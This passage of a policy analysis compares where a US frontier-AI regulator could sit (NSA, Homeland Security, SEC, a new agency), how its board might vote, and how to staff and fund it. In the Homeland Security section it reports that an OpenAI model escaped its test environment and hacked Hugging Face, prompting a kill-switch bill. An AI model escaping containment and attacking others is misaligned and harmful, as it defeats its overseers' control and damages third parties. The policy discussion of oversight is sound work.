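The NSA has mathematicians, skilled hackers and classified computers, and it can see what foreign intelligence services are trying to do. That knowledge helps in judging test results. A model that finds a certain kind of software flaw is more worrying if a hostile government is already looking for such flaws, and an ordinary regulator might never learn that it is. A separate bipartisan bill would direct the NSA's AI Security Center to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from foreign adversaries, FedScoop reported.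 Advising companies on how to protect their models fits the agency's work much better than licensing would.

The main objection is that the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. According to press reports, it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and warned the company only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. In 2017 hackers whom the United States later identified as North Korean used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. If the NSA tested a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, it would have reason both to keep the model from the public and to use it itself.

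The government has already shown some of this interest. Mills reports that on June 26, 2026, while the export restrictions on Anthropic were in force, Commerce let roughly 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. The public version, Fable 5, stayed restricted for several more days. This may have been the right decision, because defenders needed the stronger model to repair their software. But the government did not publish its reasoning, so outsiders could not tell whether it had weighed its own use of the model against everyone else's.

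An NSA regulator would always be secretive. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a test for hacking ability may help hackers and lets developers train their models to pass it. But the company under review also needs to know what standard it has to meet. In a letter published in August 2026, Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators challenged the administration's "opaque standards" for judging national security risk (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). Gillibrand sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so she has far better access to secrets than most developers.

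If an American spy agency examined every major model before release, foreign customers might also suspect that the agency had left itself a backdoor, and the developer would struggle to prove that there wasn't one. The Defense Department's legal dispute with Anthropic would add to the problem, because one part of the department would be judging the models of a company that another part was fighting.

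### The Department of Homeland Security

Another bill would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, shortly after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve records for investigators.

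Under a bipartisan bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. A company without a working kill switch could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order could face up to $20 million, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

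CISA is used to working in public. It warns companies about software flaws that attackers are exploiting and publishes instructions for fixing them. It also knows the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems, who would need to be contacted if a model escaped. It has much less experience testing models, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. It would be a reasonable choice for responding to a model already causing damage on the internet, but a weaker one for deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

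The agency has enforced safety rules before, inspecting chemical plants to make sure that terrorists could not steal or blow up their stocks. Congress had authorised that programme only for limited periods. When it let the authority expire in July 2023, the inspections stopped, even though no one had decided that the plants were safe. AI testing could lapse in the same way under the seven-year limit in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

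### The SEC

The plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop points to the SEC as supervisor because its experience overseeing FINRA would carry over to a similar body for AI. Any other supervisor would have to write its procedures for reviewing rules and hearing appeals from scratch and then defend them in court.

The SEC could run the legal side of such a system, but its employees are mostly lawyers, accountants, examiners and economists, who would have trouble judging a private body's test for biological risk. The Federal Trade Commission had a similar problem when Congress asked it to supervise horse racing, but it could learn about doping from published science and open hearings. The SEC would also have to judge secret evidence, and it has little of the classified space and computing that the work requires. Its record on ordinary computer security is not reassuring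 either. In 2016 hackers broke into its system for company filings and traded on announcements before they became public.

The SEC's present powers concern securities. It can punish a listed company for lying to investors about the safety of its models, but it can't require a test or stop a release, so Congress would have to give it new authority over AI developers. The SEC also has duties to help companies raise capital, which AI developers need in enormous amounts, and to protect investors, who could lose billions of dollars if it suspended a leading model.

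The SEC is more open to public scrutiny than the security agencies. It votes on rules, publishes them for comment and gives reasons that a court can review. Commissioners who disagree often publish dissents, but the last Democratic commissioner left in January 2026, and commissioners from a single party are less likely to dissent publicly. This openness would not extend to the AI body's own records unless the statute required it.

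### A new agency

A new agency could have safety as its only mission. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed one in September 2023, two years before they turned to the Energy Department. Their framework called for an independent oversight body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have had to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would have covered its staff. The framework set out principles but did not specify the body's budget, leadership or timetable.

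The 2024 Romney framework also included the option of a new agency, which could recruit people specifically for AI. The framework modelled its interagency option on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments, led by the Treasury, review foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. That committee draws on many kinds of expertise, but its members have to settle their disagreements before a case can proceed, and only the president can finally prohibit a purchase.

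Starting an agency takes time, and how much depends mainly on whether it inherits a working staff.

| Body | Law enacted | Work began | What it started with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | June 1934 | July 1934 | Staff from the Federal Trade Commission, which had run an earlier securities law |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | October 1974 | January 1975 | The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff |
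| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors | July 2002 | The SEC declared it ready in April 2003 | No existing staff |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 2010 | July 2011 | Staff and duties from several agencies |
| Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority | December 2020 | Track safety rules took effect in July 2022 and doping rules in May 2023 | A new private body |
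| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes | August 2007 | The Senate confirmed its first members in August 2012 | An earlier board inside the White House |

The worst case is the privacy board, which Congress made an independent agency in 2007 but which had no members for more than four years. The consumer bureau opened on schedule but could not use all its powers over nonbank lenders until it had a director, in January 2012. An AI agency could avoid some of this delay if the statute transferred CAISI's staff and agreements to it on the first day and named an acting head. Without such a transfer, developers could release several generations of models before the agency finished its first evaluation.

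The agency could also borrow staff from other departments and agencies, as the AI Safety Institute did in November 2024 when it set up a task force on national security testing. Its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories took part. A House draft described by Cybersecurity Dive would have the Commerce Department's standards institute and the Energy Department build shared centres for testing AI security, with federal laboratories and private companies as partners.

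A hub of borrowed staff can start quickly and doesn't permanently take scarce experts away from their own agencies. But a department may lend whoever it can most easily spare, and may call its best people back during a crisis, when the hub needs them. Borrowed employees also depend on their home department for their next promotion. S. 5616 dealt with part of this problem by requiring loans of at least a year. An AI regulator should probably employ its own engineers to test every model, and borrow specialists, such as virologists, whom it needs only for some cases.

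### One dangerous model, three regulators

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus and correct the mistakes that usually defeat amateurs. The developer's tests point to this danger, but its scientists disagree about how much the model adds to what a student could find in a library.

If the regulator is in Commerce and works under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the developer's private assessor has 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, who can suspend the model. CAISI can repeat the tests if the developer agrees. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) in June provided for classified and unclassified evaluations, also by voluntary agreement. CAISI's engineers can measure how well the model answers, but they would need biologists from the Energy Department's laboratories or the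 Department of Health and Human Services to say whether its instructions would work, and the intelligence agencies to say whether any group is trying to make such a virus. Commerce can stop the weights from going abroad on its own, because it runs export controls.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, an Energy Department regulator could demand a model's weights and have its own biologists test the model on its own secure computers. It would probably have the best evidence soonest. It would still need the intelligence agencies for information about terrorists, though the department has a small intelligence office. If the tests confirmed the danger, the department could give the developer a damning report but couldn't stop the release, because the developer would have met the law's requirement by taking part. The department would have to ask Commerce for an export restriction or the White House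 to put pressure on the company.

A stand-alone agency with the licensing power of the 2023 framework could refuse the licence without having to persuade a cabinet secretary. But until it built its own laboratories, it would need the Energy Department for the secure tests and the Department of Health and Human Services for much of the biology. It would have to ask the Commerce Department to keep the model's weights in the country. If the developer released the model anyway, the agency would need the Justice Department to take the developer to court, unless Congress had let the agency bring its own cases.

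If the model had already leaked, any of the three would have to alert the Department of Health and Human Services, so that hospitals could watch for unusual infections and companies that make DNA to order could watch for suspicious requests.

Scientific help is easier to arrange than legal power. The Energy Department's laboratories already do paid work for other agencies, so a regulator housed elsewhere could sign an agreement in advance and have a model tested within days. But only Congress can give the regulator the power to stop a release. That favours choosing a host agency for its legal powers and freedom from conflicting missions, and having the statute require the laboratories to answer the regulator's requests by a deadline.

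## Who should sit on the board?

Most of the bills that would put the regulator in the Commerce Department give it a single head, such as the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. The proposals for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would give it a board. A single head can sign an emergency order without calling a meeting, and Congress knows whom to question if the order was a mistake. If the head leaves, the president can usually name an acting head under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act.

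The drawback of a single director is that so much depends on one appointment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a single director, so nobody else at the top had a vote when its new acting director, Russell Vought, told the staff in February 2025 to stop nearly all their work. Vought's supporters thought the bureau had overreached for years, while its defenders thought he was abandoning consumers.

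On a five-member board, he would have needed at least two other members to agree with him. Because members arrive in different years, some will also remember why the regulator adopted a rule, and a member who loses a vote can publish a dissent. *Slaughter* weakened these advantages for government commissions, whose members the president can now dismiss, but not for a private SRO. But members of any board can blame one another for a bad decision, and too many empty seats can stop the board from deciding anything.

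### Empty seats

The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, the minimum number who must take part for a decision to count. President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, leaving two members. Courts briefly reinstated her, but otherwise the board had no quorum until the Senate confirmed two new members that December. Its regional staff kept investigating complaints and running union elections, but anyone who appealed to the board had to wait.

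The two remaining members couldn't decide cases on their own. An earlier pair decided almost 600 cases from 2008 to 2010, but the Supreme Court held in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) that they had lacked the authority. The president couldn't name acting members either, because the Vacancies Act doesn't cover boards of this kind.

If an AI commission lost its quorum, it would hold up every new model under a law that required its approval before each release, but none under a law that let developers release models unless it objected. Congress could reduce the risk of losing a quorum by letting members stay for a while after their terms end, as SEC commissioners may, though this wouldn't help if a president dismissed them. It could also give the staff explicit authority to keep testing models and to issue short-term emergency orders without a quorum.

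### How existing bodies divide their seats

| Body | Seats | Who fills them | Limits on membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 | The president, with the Senate's consent | At most three from one party |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | 5 | The SEC, after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve | Exactly two who are or have been certified public accountants |
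| Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority | 9 | A committee of outsiders chose the first board and recommends later members | Five from outside the industry, four from within it |
| FINRA | 22 to 25 | Member firms elect seven industry governors, and the board appoints most of the others | The chief executive, 10 industry governors and a larger number of public governors |

The nuclear commission's party limit keeps one party from taking every seat but doesn't address industry influence. Congress was worried about that influence when it created the accounting board in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It wanted some members who understood audits, but too few to outvote the rest. An accountant who chairs the board must have been out of practice for at least five years, and no member may take money from an accounting firm, apart from fixed payments such as a pension.

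FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, reserves board seats for the companies it regulates. Firms elect seven governors: three to represent small firms, one for mid-sized firms and three for large firms, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Without these categories, the largest brokerages might win all seven seats. Thomas notes that public governors outnumber industry governors by 12 to 10 on the current board.

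On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest board allowed would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive, so the industry governors could win a vote on their own. On the largest board, they would hold 10 of 20 seats, and the chief executive could decide the vote if the two groups disagreed. Public members would keep their majority on the audit committee but could lose it on the nominating and regulatory policy committees.

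The public majority on FINRA's board dates from a 1996 settlement, in which the SEC imposed 14 conditions on FINRA's predecessor after the Nasdaq pricing scandal. FINRA argues that the conflict of interest behind the scandal ended in 2006, when its predecessor sold its stake in Nasdaq, and that a smaller board with more industry expertise would work better. The SEC took comments on the proposal until December 4, according to its *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*. Anyone who proposes a "FINRA for AI" will soon have to specify whether they mean FINRA with its current board or with the proposed one.

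### Seats in the AI proposals

In April 2026 Thomas proposed one seat for each member company, plus independent directors whom the supervising agency would approve. He expected the independents to focus on safety and the companies to defend the pace of development. With a dozen member companies, however, an independent majority would require a board of at least 25, and each new member company would shift the balance.

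By July, Thomas had changed his mind and proposed that developers elect a smaller number of industry governors, with independents outnumbering them by two or three. He thinks an elected governor is less likely to push for a rule that helps only one company. He would still accept one seat per founding company for a transitional period if that were politically necessary to reach a deal. Governors would serve staggered terms longer than a president's four-year term.

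In his essay, Hassabis wrote only that the board of his standards body should include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a "majority-independent board" with winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The open-source seats need a careful definition. Meta, Nvidia and Amazon have all released models whose weights anyone can download, so an open-source seat could go to another industry representative.

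Thomas would rather have governors with political judgement and experience of challenging management, and compares the ideal candidate to an activist investor. He has a point, since a company's lawyers may find a brilliant researcher easy to handle. But the board would have to decide whether a disputed test result justifies stopping a release, and shrewd generalists would have to take the staff's word for what the result means. Some of the independent members should therefore be able to interpret an evaluation themselves.

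Google also wants a mix of independent directors and industry representatives, but its paper gives no numbers or voting rules. Reports of the Treasury-backed plan give even less detail. According to Claims Journal, AI companies and Wall Street firms would both get a larger role in setting safety standards, but the sources did not describe any board seats. Banks would be useful critics of a model's hacking ability because they are among the most likely victims of such hacking. But they also lend to and invest in AI companies, so they wouldn't be neutral. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, the administration circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organisation, but the drafting stalled.

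Nguyen and colleagues doubt that other countries would accept the findings of a purely American, industry-funded body, so they would reserve seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments. A British or Japanese official could help persuade other countries, but might have to leave the room whenever the board discussed secret American intelligence.

### How thirteen votes can add up

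Suppose an AI body has thirteen directors: five from companies, seven independents and one government official. If a rule needs a majority of seven votes, the company directors can't pass one alone, and they can't block one that all seven independents support.

Supermajority requirements protect against hasty regulation, but on a board like this they also give the industry a veto. If a rule needs nine votes, the independents and the official are one vote short even when all eight agree. Five companies that vote together can therefore block any rule, even though independents hold most of the seats.

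Recusal, when a director withdraws from a decision because of a conflict of interest, also changes the result. The effect depends on whether the law always requires nine votes or requires two-thirds of the directors eligible to vote. Both rules require nine votes when all thirteen directors can vote.

| Who withdraws | Directors left | If a rule always needs nine votes | If a rule needs two-thirds of eligible directors |
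|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 | The other eight need one company vote | Nine votes needed, so the other eight need one company vote |
| One company director | 12 | The other eight still need one company vote | Eight votes needed, so the companies lose their veto |
| All five company directors | 8 | Nothing can pass | Six votes needed |

If a decision needs a fixed number of yes votes, a director who withdraws has the same effect as one who votes no. A company linked to that director could therefore keep much of its influence over the decision while appearing to stay out of it.

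Independent directors will sometimes have to withdraw as well. Suppose the board is voting on whether to suspend one developer's model, by a simple majority of eligible directors. The developer's own director withdraws, and so do three independents who have worked with the company. That leaves four company directors, four independents and the government's appointee. If the two groups vote against each other, the appointee decides, which is awkward for a body that Congress made private partly to keep such decisions away from the president.

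A poor quorum rule could let the company directors pass rules or block meetings even though they are a minority. If seven directors are enough for a meeting and a majority of those present decides, five company directors could meet with two independents and pass a rule by five votes to two. With a quorum of nine, the company directors could prevent any meeting by staying away, because only eight directors would be left. The simplest solution is to set the quorum at seven or eight and require seven votes for every rule, however many directors attend. A panel of independents could make decisions about a single company, where recusals are most likely.

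### Who counts as independent?

Thomas summarises FINRA's basic test for a public governor as having no material business relationship with a member firm. This works fairly well in a field with thousands of firms and a large supply of retired judges, professors and executives. But in frontier AI, many of the people who understand the models have worked for the few companies that develop them, own shares in those companies or depend on them for grants and free computing time.

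Some ties to AI companies are trivial, such as those of a professor whose pension is in an index fund and who therefore owns a little of Google and Microsoft, as much of the country does. It is harder to judge a researcher who left OpenAI two years ago and kept her shares, or an academic whose laboratory runs experiments on computers borrowed from a developer. The head of a safety charity may take no money from any AI company but rely on a donor who owns a large stake in Anthropic.

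The committees of outside experts that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs have faced conflicts of interest for decades. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one participant disclosed a conflict, yet only 1% of committee members withdrew. Excluding the conflicted votes would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug under review but would not have changed which side had the majority. Genevieve Pham-Kanter later studied votes from 1997 to 2011 and found that members with financial ties only to the drug's maker tended to vote for it, while members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

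These studies suggest that an AI regulator should be strictest about ties to a single developer, although drug advisers aren't regulators and their votes aren't binding. A sensible rule would bar independent directors from holding any individual developer's shares or options, taking its grants or consulting for it, but would allow diversified funds. It could also require several years between working for a developer and joining the board. The New York Stock Exchange uses three years for the independent directors of listed companies. Ties to several developers are less reassuring for an AI board than Pham-Kanter's results might suggest, because the board would often vote on rules that affect all developers alike. An expert with money from every developer would have no favourite among them but might still prefer a lenient rule.

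A person who passes the test when appointed may fail it later, a problem that Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift". FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) for its June vote describes by-laws that end a governor's term if most of the other governors find that the person no longer fits the seat's category and that staying would upset the required mix. But governors may not want to embarrass a colleague. Directors of an AI body could instead file their financial interests publicly each year, and the supervising agency could check the filings.

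### Who should choose the independents?

Under Thomas's plan, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates to the full board. A candidate would need the support of both a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto the board's choice. Thomas hopes this would select people whom the companies respect and the other independents trust.

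On the thirteen-seat board, three of the five company directors could then reject any independent candidate. They would rarely need to, because the committee would soon learn not to propose anyone with a record of criticising the industry. The agency's veto has a similar problem, since the president controls the agency. A candidate would have to be acceptable to both the largest developers and the White House, and some of the most useful people would be acceptable to neither.

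The SEC's way of filling the accounting board gives the industry no veto, but under the *Lebron* test, that method would probably make an AI body part of the government. As a compromise, the sitting independent members could choose their successors from lists drawn up by outside institutions such as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and the industry could comment publicly on the candidates. A board that picks its own successors can become insular, so the law would have to limit the number of terms members can serve.

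None of these methods works for the first board, because no independent directors are in place yet. Thomas suggests using a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervising agency, civil society and politics, or naming the directors in the statute, though the second option raises legal problems. Whoever chooses the first directors will influence the body for years, particularly if those directors help choose their successors.

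### Do public members change decisions?

The evidence that outsiders make a board stricter is thin. Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen (2010) compared how often the state boards that license American doctors disciplined them between 1993 and 2003. Most of these boards combine doctors with members of the public. Public oversight made no detectable difference to how often boards disciplined doctors. Boards with more staff and boards that were organisationally independent of the state government did so more often.

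FINRA's public majority followed a scandal, but nobody can isolate its effect because the 1996 settlement also imposed other conditions, including an independent internal audit. Some investors' advocates doubt that the public seats make much difference. In a statement carried by Mondo Visione, PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, questioned the independence of FINRA's board and complained that the industry wins over 70% of the cases decided in FINRA's arbitration system. But the board doesn't decide those cases, and the figure could also mean that many weak claims reach a hearing.

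Lay members on medical boards were usually a minority with other jobs, so the evidence about them may not apply to a full-time independent majority. But the finding about staff makes sense, because a director who receives a 300-page safety assessment two days before a vote can't challenge it without help. Independent directors of an AI body should probably be full-time, or at least have a few technical advisers who work only for them.

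### Should companies have votes at all?

The best argument for company seats is that developers know things outsiders don't. Details of how they train and test their models are secret or unwritten, and a director from a developer can warn the board that a proposed test would be easy to cheat or would take six months to run. Companies are also more likely to accept rules they helped to write. Thomas adds that they already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a board would move some of this influence into a formal, public process. Companies would still have strong reasons to lobby the supervising agency and Congress, though.

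Votes also give companies power over their competitors. In North Carolina, a state board of six practising dentists, a hygienist and one consumer told people without dental licences, who charged less than dentists did, to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board is not immune from antitrust law if people active in the market control it and the state doesn't actively supervise it. AI developers could similarly favour tests that a large company can afford and a start-up can't. Some developers also own stakes in others, as Google and Amazon do in Anthropic, so five company directors might not represent five separate interests.

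Confidentiality is another difficulty. The board would see the weaknesses of unreleased models, and a director from OpenAI should not read about weaknesses in Google's. If company directors had to leave for every such discussion, they would miss much of the board's most important work.

AI companies can share their knowledge with the board without having votes on it. In Thomas's own July plan, technical staff would draft the rules with help from employees on loan from developers, and the board would mainly approve the rules and settle disputes. He would also create a committee of the developers' safety officers, who could warn the board directly about new risks. If that committee worked, the companies' expertise would be a much weaker reason to give company directors votes.

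The FDA's drug committees follow roughly this approach, with an industry representative who can join the discussion but can't vote. The electricity industry's self-regulatory organisation, one of the models Google cites, requires every board member except the chief executive to be independent of the industry. Companies still have a good deal of power there, because their representatives elect the board and vote on draft standards before it does.

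A regulator can ignore its advisory committee. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisers had voted against it almost unanimously, and three of them resigned. But their objections were public, and the agency had to explain its decision. The law could likewise require an AI board to publish developers' objections to a proposed rule and answer them in writing before voting. Developers would probably fight harder against a law that gave them no votes, and Congress may have to give them a few seats to get it passed. In that case a simple majority of the full board should be enough to adopt a rule, so that the developers' members can't block it by themselves.

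## How large should it be, and where should its money come from?

A regulator that tests frontier models itself would probably need about 150 people and roughly $70 million a year. That would make it much larger than CAISI but far smaller than most safety regulators. The money could come from Congress each year, from fees on developers, or from a standing source that Congress creates once. Under each arrangement, somebody could weaken the regulator by restricting its funding.

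### What comparable bodies have

CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology, so the think tank IFP puts its total for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos came out. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still gave the allocation as $10 million.

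CAISI has a lot to do for that money. Besides testing models, it has to look for backdoors in foreign systems and help write security guidelines, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page that uses the center's new official name.

Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year (about $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff, while The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its total staff at roughly 100. CAISI therefore probably has around 30 people, though the exact number depends on whom Transformer counted.

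In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, nearly two years of its present budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government is also disbanding the department that houses the institute. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models.

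The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025 and started in 2024 with about €46.5 million. Many of its staff are lawyers, economists and policy officials, and part of the office promotes European AI, so far fewer of them can evaluate a frontier model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had roughly 2,800 staff and a budget of about $940 million in fiscal 2025. It oversees 94 power reactors and thousands of smaller users of radioactive material. An AI regulator would oversee perhaps a dozen companies, so it could be much smaller than the NRC and still know each company well.

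### How many evaluators?

If five developers each release four major models a year, the regulator would have 20 evaluations to run. If each evaluation takes 12 people six weeks, or 72 person-weeks, the year's work comes to 1,440 person-weeks. An employee works about 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, so the regulator would need about 33 full-time evaluators. The team size and the six weeks are assumptions, and the number of evaluators needed rises or falls in proportion to each.

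| Assumptions | Evaluations a year | Person-weeks | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four releases per developer | 20 | 1,440 | 33 |
| Eight releases per developer | 40 | 2,880 | 65 |
| Four releases, plus two models that only the developer's own staff use | 30 | 2,160 | 49 |
| Eight releases, plus two internal models | 50 | 3,600 | 82 |
| Four releases, with private assessors (IVOs) running every test; the regulator repeats five and has two people spend four weeks checking each of the other 15 | 5 repeated, 15 checked | 480 | 11 |

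Delegation cuts the government's own team by two-thirds, but the IVOs would still need 33 evaluators to do the tests, so the country would need 44 people in all. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questions whether delegation makes sense at this scale. In her commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint, she notes that governments license private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, as with the security of cloud services. With about five frontier developers, government testers could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Her argument is weaker further down the table, and she accepts that combining government and private testers may be reasonable if the number of models grows.

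A finished evaluation also depends on people who don't appear in the table. IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would spend $24.6 million a year on developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million on running the tests and monitoring the field. At that ratio, a regulator with 33 evaluators would need about 59 people to build tests. A desk that receives incident reports day and night takes about five people, so two desks would take ten. This estimate also includes 30 lawyers, auditors and rule-writers, which is a guess, and one support worker for every eight other employees. The total is about 148 people.

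IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, assuming a salary at the top of the ordinary federal scale. It adds 10% for other overheads, then adds 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% for computing. By that method, the 148 people would cost about $67 million a year. The 33 evaluators would cost more in pay and benefits than CAISI's whole regular budget.

Other estimates are in the same range or higher. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million to carry out all its present tasks, which don't include writing binding rules or penalising anyone. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for at least $100 million a year, whether CAISI or IVOs examine the models. Sexton notes that the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute asks for the same amount.

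Computing makes up less than $5 million of the $67 million yearly bill because, as Khan explains, an evaluator only has to run a model, which is far cheaper than training one. Secure computers for classified tests cost more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing. The center would cost $67–155 million a year to run and another $155–275 million to set up. A regulator could avoid part of the setup cost by using the Energy Department's classified machines. Britain's institute similarly uses existing machines for its ordinary computing. It has priority access to public supercomputers and research machines worth more than £1.5 billion, which don't come out of the £66 million.

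### What happens when the tester is late

OpenAI's plan makes testing compulsory, but the requirement lapses if CAISI misses the deadline. Khan objects that the test is therefore compulsory only if CAISI can finish it in time. With 24 evaluators instead of 33, the regulator would have two teams, each able to complete seven six-week evaluations a year. Together they could complete 14, so at least six of the 20 models would reach the public without a finished test.

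Even 33 evaluators might not be enough, because they make fewer than three teams and releases aren't evenly spaced. If four developers finished models in the same month, the regulator would need 48 people to test them at once. A developer with something to hide could choose a busy month. Khan suggests that if the regulator misses a deadline, it should get a time-limited extension, instead of the developer getting automatic permission.

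Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would have to wait for approval, which would give them good reason to lobby for more examiners. They would gain nothing from a better-staffed regulator if they could release their models untested. Drug companies accepted fees in 1992 partly because the FDA was taking about two years to review a typical new drug.

### Money from Congress each year

Congress normally funds an agency in two steps. One law authorises spending up to a certain amount, and a separate yearly appropriation provides the money, often much less than the authorised amount. For 2024, Congress authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation but appropriated about $9.1 billion.

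The Great American AI Act draft would take only the first step, authorising $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act authorises no funding, and its only power to charge fees is a narrow one tied to the disclosure statements that large developers must file.

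The AI Security and Innovation Act, the narrower bill that the House Science Committee approved in June, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Transformer reported that members wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule kept the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock told Transformer that with $20 million, CAISI could do what it does now "but maybe a little bit better".

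The bills of November and December 2026 would need very different sums. The SAFE AI Act draft would need staffing closer to the larger figures in the table, because it relies on government evaluators and covers internal models. Schiff's bill and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act could manage with fewer evaluators, because private assessors would do the testing. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost only after a committee approves it, and no committee has approved any of the three.

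Annual appropriations keep a regulator answerable to Congress, but they stop when Congress can't agree on a budget. During the 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025, many agencies sent most of their staff home, while the federal bank regulators, which don't depend on appropriations, stayed open. AI developers would presumably keep releasing models during a shutdown.

The Commerce Department could find money for CAISI without waiting for Congress. IFP notes that NIST's leaders can reallocate roughly 70% of the agency's main research account, which totals about $1.1 billion. A later secretary could move the money back just as easily. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and joint projects at NIST. For a regulator, gifts are worse than compulsory fees because a donor who dislikes a test result can stop giving.

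### Fees on the industry

Since fiscal 2021 the NRC has had to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some exempt activities, from the companies it licenses. It bills them for work on their applications, at a little over $300 an hour in fiscal 2025, and charges each operating reactor an annual fee of more than $5 million. Taxpayers pay little, but the fees go to the Treasury, and Congress still decides each year how much the commission may spend.

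Hourly billing can become a way to control the regulator. In Executive Order 14300, President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to enforce its new licensing deadlines through fixed caps on the hourly fees it could recover. If a review ran past its deadline, the commission would lose money unless the applicant had caused the delay. An AI regulator paid per evaluation would face the same pressure to finish a test early.

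The FDA charges drug companies an annual fee for each approved product and a fee for each application, which in fiscal 2026 is about $4.7 million if the application includes clinical data. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs, and the staff added with that money made reviews much faster. Congress has to renew the system every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals, including review times, with the industry.

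The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, though Carpenter's group later reached a similar conclusion. The study concerns deadlines more than fees, but companies got the deadlines in exchange for the fees.

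The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI collect fees from IVOs and large developers on top of its $100 million. Congress could protect the public share by copying a condition in the drug law, which lets the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a minimum. Otherwise Congress might cut CAISI's Treasury funding by as much as the fees bring in.

### Money outside appropriations

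Bank regulators collect and spend money without a yearly vote in Congress. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges each bank an assessment based mainly on its assets. By statute this money doesn't count as appropriated funds, and the White House budget office can't release it in portions as it does for most agencies.

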